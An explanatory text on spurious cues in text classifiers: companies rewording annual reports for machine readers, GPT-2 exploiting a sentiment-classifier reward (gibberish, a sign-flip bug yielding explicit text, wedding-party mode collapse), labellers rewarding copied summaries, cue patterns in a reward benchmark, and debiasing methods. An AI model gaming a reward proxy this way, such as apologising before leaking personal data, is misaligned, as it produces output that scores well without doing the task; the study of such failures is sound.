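The attack on FinBERT searched automatically for wordings that change a classifier's output but keep the meaning. A company can do the same by hand when it writes its annual report, if it knows that investors will run the text through software. A language model can also do this if a developer trains it to raise a classifier's score. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the company's case is adversarial Goodhart. Training a language model hard enough can lead to extremal Goodhart, where the model writes text unlike anything the classifier was trained on.

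### A list of negative words for finance

Listed companies in the United States file an annual report called a 10-K. Researchers often measured its tone by counting words on the negative list of the Harvard dictionary, which was made for psychology and sociology. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) applied this list to 50,115 reports from 1994 to 2008 and found that 73.8% of the words counted as negative are not usually negative in finance. The list includes "tax", "cost", "board", "liability" and "vice", which in a 10-K is often part of the title "vice-president".

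"Tax" and "liability" appear in nearly every report, so counting them as negative mostly adds noise, which makes any real link between tone and share prices look weaker. "Mine", "cancer", "crude" and "tire" are more troublesome because they identify an industry. If mining shares fall for an unrelated reason, a researcher who counts "mine" as negative may conclude that gloomy reports caused the fall. "Mine" is then a spurious cue, like "horror" in a film review.

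Loughran and McDonald compiled a replacement list of 2,337 words that usually have negative implications in finance. It includes "felony", "litigation", "restated" and "misstatement", none of which are on the Harvard list. To compare the lists, they sorted firms into five groups by the proportion of negative words in their reports and measured each firm's stock return, relative to the market, over the four days from the filing date. Firms that used more negative words had lower returns when the new list was used, but there was no pattern with the Harvard list. The new list did not predict returns after those four days, so it did not offer a profitable trading strategy.

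They also explain why positive words had been little use in earlier research. Companies often report bad news by negating a positive word, as in "did not benefit", but they rarely report good news by negating a negative one, as in "not downgraded". A program that only counts words will therefore make more mistakes with positive words than with negative ones.

The effect of a word on the score also depends on the formula. Besides the plain share of negative words, Loughran and McDonald tried a weighted count, in which a word that occurs n times in a report contributes

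w = (1 + ln n) / (1 + ln a) × ln(N / d)

where a adjusts for the length of the report, N is the number of reports and d is the number that contain the word. "Loss" occurs 1.79 million times in the sample, or about 36 times per report, and more than 90% of the reports contain it. Before the adjustment for length, 36 uses of "loss" contribute at most 0.48. "Aggravates" occurs only ten times in the whole sample, so a single use contributes at least 8.5.

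With this weighting, the two lists generally gave similar results because common words such as "tax" hardly counted. If a company deletes "loss" a dozen times to get a better score, it lowers the plain share of negative words but barely changes the weighted count.

### Whether companies avoid the listed words

Programs downloaded annual and quarterly company reports 360,861 times in 2003 and around 165 million times in 2016, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether companies with more of these downloads write differently.

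Companies with many machine readers differ in other ways from companies with few, so a simple comparison of the two groups would not answer the question. Cao and colleagues therefore compared the periods before and after Loughran and McDonald published their list in 2011, since companies could not know which words were on it before then. They also compared the words that algorithms count as negative with words that are negative only in dictionaries meant for human readers.

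The table illustrates the logic with invented numbers, which give each group of words as a share of the whole report.

| Companies | Words on the new list: before / after 2011 | Words only in the other dictionaries: before / after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Many machine readers | 1.6% / 1.3% | 4.0% / 3.9% |
| Few machine readers | 1.6% / 1.5% | 4.0% / 3.9% |

After 2011, the use of words from the new list falls by 0.3 percentage points among companies with many machine readers and by 0.1 points among the others. The difference between these changes, called the difference-in-differences, is 0.2 points. Use of words from the other dictionaries falls equally in both groups, so a general change in how much companies write about unpleasant subjects can't explain the 0.2 points.

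Cao and colleagues found that companies that could expect more machine downloads avoided the words that algorithms treat as negative, relative to the other words. They also used a second measure of machine readership, the share of a company owned by investors equipped with AI, and a second event, the release of BERT in 2018. The effect was stronger among companies that had more to gain from a good impression, such as those that needed outside financing, and among those with less to fear from lawsuits. We would expect this if companies weigh the benefit of a better score against the cost of getting it, as people do in Hennessy and Goodhart's model.

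### Other explanations for the change in wording

The companies with many machine readers may have had better news after 2011. The comparison with the other dictionaries is weaker evidence against this than it seems. If those dictionaries resemble the Harvard list, many of the words found only in them are ones like "tax" and "board", which a company uses as often in a good year as in a bad one. If fewer companies were sued or had to correct their accounts, "litigation" and "restated" would become rarer but "tax" would not, so good news could produce the same pattern as deliberate avoidance.

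Speech-analysis software also scored managers of companies with many machine readers as sounding more positive and excited. The managers may have trained themselves to speak that way, or they may have been in a better mood because business was good.

Companies could also have avoided the listed words because of human investors. The 2011 article reported that share prices tended to do worse after reports with many of these words, which is a reason to avoid them even if no program reads the text. Machine readership could also be related to this avoidance because a company that attracts many automated downloads probably attracts many analysts and employs more people to polish its reports. Downloads are only a proxy for what Cao and colleagues want to measure, since a program may store a report without scoring its tone.

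The second event makes a coincidence less likely, because an alternative explanation must account for changes around both 2011 and 2018. But the two events are not equally informative, since an editor can see from a word list exactly which words to delete, and BERT has no such list. To learn which phrases lower BERT's score, a company would have to run drafts through its own model and see how the score changes. Some companies may do this, but it takes more skill than looking up words.

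The timing, the choice of words and the differences between companies make deliberate avoidance the most plausible explanation for at least part of the change. This evidence doesn't show whether the measure also became worse. If a company writes that it "settled a dispute" instead of mentioning "litigation", a human reader learns roughly the same thing, but the word count no longer includes it. Cao and colleagues consider both that writing for machines may spread information better and that it may lead to manipulation. A direct test would repeat Loughran and McDonald's comparison of word counts and share prices on later reports. If the relationship had weakened mainly among companies with many machine readers, that would be Goodhart's law in its original sense.

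### A sentiment classifier as the reward

A language model can try millions of texts, while a company rewrites its report once a year. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used it to reward GPT-2 for positive writing. GPT-2 continued book passages of 32 to 64 tokens with 24 tokens of its own. The reward r was the classifier's log-odds that the text was positive, the same quantity as the score s in the word-count model. Reinforcement learning then made high-reward continuations more likely over about two million attempts.

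The researchers did not use r alone. They subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R = r − β · ln(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to its continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to the same continuation, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a continuation 1,000 times as likely, the penalty is 6.9β. The average of ln(π/ρ) over the model's own continuations is called the KL divergence. In a related experiment, where human judgements of sentiment supplied the reward, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep this average near 10. A typical continuation was then about 22,000 times as likely as before training, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

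The penalty preserves some variety in the output and keeps the text within the range where the reward is still a valid measure. It also supplies a part of the goal that the reward leaves out, since a sentiment score does not measure whether a continuation is coherent or stays on the subject. Without the penalty, the model continued one passage about a woman's love for a man with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and a second attempt produced the same words. Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety, but the model still wrote nonsense, including "Love this ride instantly", which sounds like a fragment of a product review. Such a sentence is far from any review in the classifier's training data, so training would not have taught the classifier to give it a low score.

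Even with the penalty, the classifier was a poor substitute for human judgement. Ziegler and colleagues trained another version of GPT-2 on 5,000 human comparisons. A person made each comparison by choosing the most positive and happy of four continuations. When three people compared the two models' continuations of each of 1,024 passages, the majority preferred the version trained on human choices in 77% of cases. A classifier trained on product reviews presumably misses much of what makes a scene in a novel happy. But the comparison favours the second model, because the judges came from the same labelling company as the people whose choices had trained it. The researchers warn that a model can do well in such a test by fitting the habits of its labellers. The labellers also often disagreed with each other, with two of them picking the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time,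 compared with 25% for guessing.

An accident during the project shows that the penalty keeps text fluent whatever the reward is. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would probably have led to gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language while training pushed it toward the worst possible score. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training had finished.

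### The wedding parties

A better-known story concerns a model that steered every text it continued to a wedding party. Its earliest traceable source is *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 forum post by a writer who uses the name Janus. According to the post, people at OpenAI accidentally overtrained a GPT model on a reward for positive sentiment while "Paul" worked there. "Paul" is evidently Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2019 paper. The model usually reached the wedding party through a plausible turn of the plot, but at least once it inserted a section break and began a new story about a wedding.

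The story is poorly documented. The post reports it second-hand, some years after the event, and does not specify the classifier, the strength of the penalty or the number of texts examined. The main text of the 2019 paper mentions neither weddings nor a model that behaved like this, so the paper should not be cited as the source, although its experiments are similar enough to make the story believable. The anecdote is good evidence that people at OpenAI remembered such a model, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

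One commenter on the post suggested that the reward came from a weak predictor of sentiment that was more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The effect of such a preference can be calculated. For a given β, the best possible policy gives each continuation a probability proportional to

ρ · e^(r/β)

Suppose the original model continues a story with a happy reunion one time in ten, a wedding party one time in a thousand, and a particular string of enthusiastic nonsense one time in a trillion. Let their rewards be 4, 6 and 10. The table shows how the probability would be divided among them.

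| Strength of the penalty (β) | Reunion | Wedding party | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 7% | Almost 0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 60% | Almost 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

With a strong penalty, the model writes about reunions more often than weddings. As the penalty weakens, it writes mostly about weddings, and then mostly nonsense. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same kind of training could produce both the gibberish in the 2019 paper and the fluent weddings in the anecdote. Real training does not exactly reach the best possible policy. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, the trained models were still clearly below it after two million continuations.

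Unlike "Spielberg", a wedding is a real sign of positive sentiment, since most readers would agree that a wedding party is a happy event. Each continuation, read alone, may deserve its high score. But the developers also wanted each story to follow from its opening and different stories to end differently, and the reward measured neither. Because the reward depends on one text at a time, it doesn't fall when the model has already written a hundred weddings.

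Janus calls this loss of variety "mode collapse" and attributes the wedding parties to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that Ziegler and colleagues helped to develop. But the post's main example was another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and Janus later added that a different training method had produced similar behaviour in that model. Repetitive output alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has been exploiting a reward.

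### Cues in human preferences

Replacing the sentiment classifier with human judgement does not remove the problem, because people also judge by cues. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this when they rewarded GPT-2 for summaries that labellers preferred. A reward model, which is a network trained to predict people's choices, gave each summary a number r. It was trained so that the probability of choosing a summary b out of four would be

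P(b) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

Anything that makes labellers choose a summary more often, for good reasons or bad ones, therefore raises its reward. After training on 60,000 such comparisons, GPT-2 copied 98% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles and 71% of those in its summaries of Reddit posts word for word from the source text.

A sentence copied from an article is usually true. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 copied summaries of each kind and found 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Labellers also preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones, by 84% to 16% for news and 96% to 4% for Reddit posts. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the ones the trained model selected. The researchers suspect that some labellers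 checked mainly for copying, because that is a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate. If so, copying served as a proxy for accuracy, and the model learned to copy because labellers rewarded it.

*UNMASK* applied its automatic search to RewardBench2 to find out which cues a newer reward model could pick up. RewardBench2 is a set of prompts with chosen and rejected answers that researchers use to test reward models. The table shows some of the patterns the search found. Purity refers to the verdict in the third column.

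| Part of the benchmark | Cue in the answer | Verdict | Odds ratio | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refusal phrase after a request for personal information | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic words such as "sorry" | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% |
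| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 84% |

A pattern with a purity of 47% can still count in an answer's favour, because most answers in the benchmark are rejected. The odds ratio implies that only about 24% of the factual answers without section headers were chosen. In the sixth part of the benchmark, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical test.

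In Ravuru and Srivastava's detailed results, the odds ratio of 161 belongs to a narrower pattern than the apologetic refusals they attribute it to. The pattern requires both a request for personal information and a refusal, while apologetic words alone have a ratio of 25.5. The 161 is also less precise than it looks. If every answer with the cue was chosen, the uncorrected ratio is infinite, so a finite number must come from a small-sample correction. With the usual correction, which adds one half to each count, about two dozen answers would be enough to produce a ratio of 161.

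A safe answer to such a request should include a refusal, so refusal as a cue is more like "excellent" than "Spielberg". The apology is closer to a spurious cue, because a model can refuse without apologizing, or apologize and still give out someone's address.

*UNMASK* relates the patterns for length to a correlation between length and reward that Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024, and to a bias towards certain formats that Zhang and colleagues documented in 2025. But contrary to a common expectation, the long answers in the Focus and Ties parts of RewardBench2 are mostly the rejected ones. A reward model that favored length would do badly on these parts, while the score of one that simply penalized length would overstate its quality.

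Ravuru and Srivastava did not test any reward model on these patterns, so their results show which cues the benchmark contains but not which ones a model uses. A tester could put "I'm sorry, but" in front of an answer that discloses personal information and see whether its reward rises. If it did, training a chat model on that reward could teach it to apologise before doing what it should have refused. To check for this, the tester would compare how often the chat model apologises before and after training, and have people judge separately whether its answers had become safer.

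## Methods for reducing reliance on cue words

The best way to make a classifier rely less on words like "Spielberg" depends mainly on what its developer knows. A developer who knows which words are misleading can remove them, while one who can only recognise sentiment words can swap those and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Other methods require groups of texts in which the cue misleads, or several data sources in which the strength of its link to the label differs. Most of these methods lower accuracy on ordinary test texts, because the spurious cue helps predict the label in those texts.

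### Removing misleading words

A developer can stop a bag-of-words classifier from reacting to "Spielberg" by deleting the name from its vocabulary. Finding all such words is harder. To find them, Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier that labels words instead of sentences.

For each heavily weighted word, their program takes the sentences that contain it and searches for other sentences with a different word in a similar context. For example, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one. "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" and its match, "it works under the direction of kevin", are both from positive sentences. The program then averages the difference in labels:

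τ = (1/N) · Σ (y − y*)

where N is the number of sentences with the word, y is the label of each sentence and y* is the label of its match. With labels of +1 and −1, the pair with "refreshing" adds 2 to the sum and the pair with "spielberg" adds 0.

Because a small dataset often contains no good match, Wang and Culotta used a logistic regression that combines τ with other measures, such as how similar the closest matches were. They trained it on a few hundred words that people had labelled as spurious or genuine. Given one spurious and one genuine word from the film reviews, the model ranked them correctly 77.6% of the time. This measure, the AUC, would be 50% for guessing. For Kindle book reviews, the AUC was 65.7%. A model trained on words from the book reviews still reached 74.1% on words from the film reviews, so a developer may not need to label new words for every subject.

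Wang and Culotta then removed words from the sentiment classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. On sentences where such words suggested the wrong label, the sentiment classifier's AUC rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for book reviews. On sentences where they suggested the right label, it fell by about 20 points in both datasets. These sentences were more common, so overall performance declined. The method also sometimes removes genuine sentiment words, because rare words have too few good matches.

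A neural network has no single weight for a name that a developer could delete. In *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022), a talk on these methods, the computer scientist He He describes an alternative that He, Zha and Wang published in 2019. They first train a deliberately biased model that sees only the spurious features. They then train the main model while adding the biased model's score to its own:

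s = s_biased + s_main

The biased model is discarded after training. In the imaginary corpus, it would give "spielberg" a score of 1.39, which corresponds to the name's purity of 80%. The average push on the name's weight w in the main model is f · (0.8 − σ(1.39 + w)). This is zero when w is zero, so on average training does not push the main model to use the name.

He et al. tested this method on the inference task, where a model can wrongly predict that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors". When the researchers chose the spurious features by hand, BERT's F1 score on such misleading pairs rose from 36.4 to 57.7, but its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. With a cruder biased model that used only the second sentence, the F1 score reached 48.1 and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The benefit thus depends on how well the developer can describe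 the cue.

Developers can also remove information about a cue from inside a trained network, as Eshuijs and colleagues did when they disabled attention heads. This is safer for names than for words like "not". He He reports that erasing information about word overlap from a model's representations made them less useful for the inference task, but erasing information about added exclamation marks did not. In *UNMASK*, a method that erases whole directions from the representation lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary inference pairs by about 15 points.

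### Swapping sentiment words automatically

Listing every spurious word is hard because almost any word can be one. Sentiment words are easier to list, and swapping them should have the same effect as the edits that Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to make. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) tested whether a program could make these swaps.

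One method looks for pairs of texts that have nearly identical contexts but opposite labels, such as "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book". If the similarity of the contexts exceeds 0.95, it treats the word that differs as a sentiment word. It found 32 such words in a set of film reviews, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them. It then replaces every sentiment word in a training text with an antonym, reverses the label and adds the new text to the training data. For example, "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive review in which the book "sounded interesting". The word "free", which was common in complaints about Kindle books, now appears with both labels.

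The table shows the accuracy of a bag-of-words logistic regression on original test texts and on versions that people edited to reverse the sentiment. Wang and Culotta tried both automatic word lists and lists that people chose, either from the heavily weighted words or from the whole vocabulary.

| Texts added to the originals | Film reviews: originals / edited | Book review sentences: originals / edited |
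|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% / 61.5% | 88.8% / 51.4% |
| Swaps of automatically found words | 74.2% / 74.4% | 86.6% / 62.4% |
| Swaps of words chosen from the heavily weighted ones | 76.0% / 81.8% | 88.2% / 66.2% |
| Swaps of words chosen from the whole vocabulary | 77.3% / 85.7% | 75.2% / 72.0% |
| Edits by crowd workers | 81.8% / 86.9% | Not available |

With fewer than 300 chosen words, the swaps helped almost as much on edited film reviews as the crowd workers' edits. Wang and Culotta found little further benefit beyond about 100 words. The loss on original texts, which they describe as slight, was 7.4 points for film reviews with the automatic list and 13.6 points for book reviews with the longest list. The crowd workers' edits caused no such loss. One likely reason is that a program reverses the label even when the swap doesn't reverse the opinion. A long complaint in which "boring"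 becomes "interesting" may still be a complaint, but the classifier is trained to treat it as praise.

The swaps also leave the classifier partly reliant on the cue. The weight of "free" shrank only from −1.41 to −0.92, probably because the program can't create a counterpart for a review that contains none of the listed words.

Wang and Culotta also tested whether penalising large weights would be enough without new texts. The best setting improved accuracy on edited texts by at most 2 points. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy on edited book reviews from 51.4% to 40.8%, which fits the earlier calculation that strong regularisation favours frequent words over reliable ones.

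### Training with necessary and sufficient words

Swapping words requires a suitable antonym for each one. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues delete words instead. They treat the words that rank highest for necessity and sufficiency as causal and the others as spurious, then train the network to respond differently depending on which kind is missing. The method worked best when they treated the top 20% of words as causal.

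In their example, "The salads at Carl are so disgusting", "disgusting" is causal and "Carl" is spurious. Deleting "Carl" should hardly change the network's representation of the sentence, but deleting "disgusting" should change it a lot. To encourage this, they add a term to the usual loss:

loss = classification loss + λ · (similarity without causal words − similarity without spurious words)

Each similarity is between the representations of the sentence before and after the deletion. The paper's formula swaps the two similarities, which would reward the opposite of what the text describes, so this is presumably a misprint.

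Cheng and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT) on film or food reviews and tested them on another dataset. Their method beat ordinary training in all 18 comparisons, by 0.1 to 4.9 percentage points. It also improved average accuracy on new texts from the dataset used for training, by 0.3 to 3.1 points.

When BERT was trained and tested on the same dataset, its largest gain was on SST-2, where accuracy rose from 90.6% to 93.7%. The BERT model that Ribeiro and colleagues tested had already reached 92.7% on SST-2 with ordinary training, so part of this gain may come from a weak baseline. Cheng and colleagues didn't report accuracy on texts where a cue suggests the wrong label. Higher accuracy on another dataset could come from less reliance on spurious words, but it could also come from better recognition of sentiment words. The method depends on the monotonicity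 assumption, so it is least reliable for negation.

### What a classifier can miss when it learns from edits

Edited texts often help less than expected, even when people write them carefully. He He's talk explains why with a toy example from a paper by Joshi and He. The original training set has two sentences, "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). An editor makes the first negative by inserting "not" and the second positive by replacing "boring" with "fascinating".

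The example uses a simple classifier in which each word's weight equals the share of positive sentences that contain it minus the share of negative ones.

| Word | Weight from the two originals | Weight after adding the two edits |
|---|---|---|
| "book" | +1 | 0 |
| "movie" | −1 | 0 |
| "good" | +1 | 0 |
| "boring" | −1 | −0.5 |
| "fascinating" | 0 | +0.5 |
| "not" | 0 | −0.5 |

The edits remove the spurious weights of "book" and "movie", as intended. But they also remove the weight of "good", because the editor left that word unchanged and it now appears once with each label. The classifier therefore scores "The film is good" at zero, which favors neither label. If the editor had replaced "good" with "bad", the weight of "good" would have been +0.5. The classifier also scores "The film is not boring" at −1, since a word-count model can't learn from these sentences that "not" reverses what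 follows.

A classifier therefore learns to use the words that editors happened to change and to ignore those they left alone, including sentiment words. More varied edits should help, and Joshi and He confirmed this for the inference task. When they used more types of edit with the same number of training examples, accuracy on a different dataset rose. Adding more edits of the same types helped less. With little training data, edited examples were more effective than ordinary ones, but the benefit soon levelled off.

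Edits can even strengthen a spurious correlation. In the inference data, 52% of the original examples with a negation word were contradictions, compared with 66% of the edited ones. Many editors probably inserted "not" because it is an easy way to contradict a sentence. When the two sentences in an example shared more than 90% of their words, the second followed from the first in 66% of the original examples and 77% of the edited ones.

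These results are compatible with the gains Kaushik and colleagues got from training on original and revised film reviews together. A long review usually contains several opinions, so reversing it requires several edits, and different workers chose different ones. Still, the toy example applies to any sentiment word that editors rarely change. *PairCFR*, a method for training on pairs of original and edited texts, addresses the same problem by adding a loss term that encourages the network to use the whole text instead of concentrating on the edited words.

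### Protecting the worst group

A developer who knows which texts contain the cue can give more weight in training to those where the cue misleads. In the imaginary corpus, the 80 negative Spielberg reviews make up 0.8% of the texts, so without the extra weight, classifying them correctly reduces the training loss only a little.

Sagawa and colleagues addressed this with group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. It minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest average loss:

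minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss in group g)

where θ stands for the model's weights and g for a group, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg. In practice, the program repeats three steps:

1. It calculates the average loss in each group on a small batch of texts.
2. It multiplies each group's importance by e^(η · loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.
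3. It adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, counting each group according to its importance.

Suppose each of the four groups starts with an importance of 25%, the negative Spielberg reviews have a loss of 1.0, and the other three groups each have a loss of 0.2. With η = 0.01, the importance of the negative Spielberg reviews rises to 43% after 100 steps if the losses stay the same.

Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, it classified nearly all the training texts correctly, so no group had a high loss left to reduce. They therefore combined group DRO with stronger regularisation. Regularisation can favour frequent cues in ordinary training, but with group DRO it makes the exceptions harder to memorise individually.

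The drop in average accuracy depends on how many texts contain little evidence of sentiment apart from the cue. Suppose that in 40 of the 400 Spielberg reviews the name is the only usable clue, and that 32 of these are positive. A classifier that relies on the name gets 32 right, and one that ignores it gets about 20 right by guessing. Accuracy on the whole corpus falls by 0.12 percentage points. Group DRO also covers only the groups the developer has defined, so a classifier trained with it may still rely on another director's name.

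Just Train Twice, a method by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, does not need group labels for the training texts:

1. The developer trains a classifier in the ordinary way, usually for a short time.
2. A program lists the training texts that this classifier gets wrong.
3. The developer trains a new classifier and gives the listed texts more weight.

The imaginary model that treats "Spielberg" as praise gets only the 80 negative Spielberg reviews wrong. If each of them counts four times in the second round of training, together they weigh as much as the 320 positive ones, and the name no longer predicts the label. But a list of errors also includes texts with wrong labels. If 300 other reviews have labels that contradict their text, a model that classifies them correctly will appear to get them wrong, and these misleading examples will also count four times.

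The method also needs enough errors in the first round, so *UNMASK* left it out of an experiment on toxic comments, where BERT's error rate was only about 3%. In the inference task, the method lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI, which BERT had not been trained on, from 80.1% to 75.4%.

Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed, is cheaper because it changes only the final part of the network:

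1. The developer trains the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. The developer freezes every layer except the last, so the network keeps computing the same features.
3. A program draws equally many texts from each group.
4. The developer fits a new last layer to these texts, usually as a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.

Retraining the last layer on a balanced sample works if the network has already learned to recognise opinions but gives too much weight to names. In the balanced sample, a name appears equally often with both labels, so it doesn't help the new last layer predict the label. If the network never learned the right features, a new last layer can't supply them. In *UNMASK*, retraining BERT's last layer for the inference task lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. *Towards Robust Text Classification* (2024) proposes retraining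 the last layer to favour features with high probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, which applies the idea behind Cheng and colleagues' word ranking to the network's internal features.

All three methods need training texts in which the cue misleads. He He describes an experiment on a dataset of question pairs that contained only 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. Removing such exceptions from the training data lowered BERT's accuracy on difficult test pairs by 7.7 points, whereas removing random pairs lowered it by 1.6. A cue with a purity of 100% has no exceptions to give more weight to.

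### Identity terms in toxic comments

The clearest results for last-layer retraining on word cues come from toxicity detection. Websites use toxicity classifiers to find comments that insult or threaten people. Many of these comments attack people for their religion, race or sexuality, and so name the group. Wang and Culotta point out that the names of ethnic groups can become associated with toxicity because members of those groups are often harassed, although the words themselves are not toxic.

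Suppose that 40% of comments that mention a group are toxic, compared with 10% of other comments. The odds of toxicity are then 0.67 with the group's name and 0.11 without it, so the name multiplies the odds by six. If the rest of a comment suggests a 20% probability of toxicity, the name raises it to 60%. A classifier that relies on the name can therefore flag a harmless comment in which someone mentions their own identity.

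CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labeled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. The version used in *UNMASK* has about 269,000 training comments and labels for eight identities. *UNMASK* measures accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments about each identity, which gives 16 groups.

The method did not use the identity labels for training. Its automatic search found ten patterns, six of which contained identity words. These six covered six of the eight labelled identities but missed "male" and "female". Other patterns included derogatory language and frequent use of "you". The method used the nine patterns that passed the strictest test on BERT to form balanced groups, and then retrained the last layer. The table compares the results with those from simpler ways of finding patterns, averaged over three training runs.

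| Training of BERT | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.6% | 59.0% |
| Last layer retrained, groups from single words associated with a label | 90.4% | 64.8% |
| Last layer retrained, groups from single words that passed a statistical test | 90.5% | 68.2% |
| Last layer retrained, groups from a language model's untested proposals | 89.7% | 65.1% |
| Last layer retrained, groups from the full *UNMASK* procedure | 91.0% | 71.8% |

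The full procedure raised worst-group accuracy by 12.9 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.6 points. The resulting worst-group accuracy is close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported using groups labelled by people. The ten single words most associated with a label were all insults and included none of the eight identities, which may be why they worked less well. After the best retraining, the classifier still got 28% of the worst group wrong.

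RoBERTa, a more advanced pretrained model than BERT, did not solve the problem. With ordinary training, it scored only 55.7% in the worst group, lower than BERT, although it was much more robust than BERT in the inference task. Last-layer retraining raised its worst-group score to 72.1%.

Making a classifier ignore identity terms can also cause it to miss attacks on those groups. When the researchers trained BERT alongside a biased model instead of retraining the last layer, the *UNMASK* patterns gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the list of insults. With the *UNMASK* patterns, the classifier was more accurate on non-toxic comments but less accurate on toxic ones for all eight identities.

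Group-based training also can't help if the groups don't correspond to a misleading cue. When the researchers applied last-layer retraining to IMDb using the opinion words from their search, accuracy barely changed (92.1% before, 91.9% after). There was little to correct because most of those words were legitimate evidence of sentiment.

### Looking for predictors that hold across sources

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can be used when a developer has neither a list of cue words nor group labels, but has data from several sources. It is designed to keep only the predictors that are stable across those sources. If 70% of the reviews that mention Spielberg are positive on one website and 90% on another, his name is an unstable predictor. "Masterpiece" should predict praise about equally well on both.

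Let Φ be the part of the model that turns a text into features, w the classifier that uses those features, and Rᵉ the average loss on source e. IRM looks for

the Φ and w that minimise Σ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w is the best possible classifier for Φ on every source

This is too hard to solve directly. A practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the score itself and treats w as a number that multiplies every score:

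minimise Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

The derivative is zero if scaling all the scores up or down would not lower the loss on that source. The penalty therefore grows when the same scores are overconfident on one source and underconfident on another.

Suppose "spielberg" is the only word with a weight and occurs in a share f of the reviews on both sites. If its weight is s and its purity on a site is p, the derivative is

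f · s · (σ(s) − p)

On the combined data, ordinary training gives a weight of 1.39, for which σ(s) is 0.8. That probability is too high for the site with 70% purity and too low for the site with 90%. Only a weight of zero makes the derivative zero on both sites, so a strong enough penalty pushes the weight towards zero. If the purity were 80% on both sites, a weight of 1.39 would incur no penalty and the classifier would keep using the name.

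The required penalty strength depends partly on how common the cue is. If the name occurs in 4% of reviews, using it lowers the combined loss by about 0.015. With λ = 100, the penalty for the full weight is 0.006, so the classifier would still benefit from using the name. With λ = 1,000, the penalty is 0.06, so the weight has to shrink.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) compared IRM with ordinary training on three tasks: judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only its last layer. In each task, they created cues that agreed with the label more often in one training source than in the other, then reversed the relationship between cue and label in the test data.

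In one experiment, the word "moon" or "sun" was inserted throughout each book review, depending on its label. Ordinary training reached 81.4% accuracy on texts like the training data but only 11.7% when the cue was reversed. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 75.8% on texts like the training data and 67.2% with the cue reversed. Across nine combinations of task and cue type, IRM lowered accuracy on texts like the training data by 2.2 to 11.7 points and raised it on texts with the reversed cue by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

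The results are less certain for cues that arise from confounding, such as "Spielberg". In the main experiments, IRM did better than ordinary training on all three tasks when the cue was reversed. But in the appendix, which compares different penalties, ordinary training was more accurate in every test with confounding. For film genres without label noise, for example, ordinary training scored 81.3% and IRM with λ = 100 scored 77.9%. The paper's text still says that IRM consistently did better and does not explain the difference.

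Grunenwald and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring cue, gender. They trained classifiers on short biographies to distinguish between two professions with different shares of men and women. Gender agreed with the typical pattern in 99% of the biographies from one training source and 80% from the other, and the test data reversed the pattern. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ordinary training and 78.8% with IRM. But for attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM reached only 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

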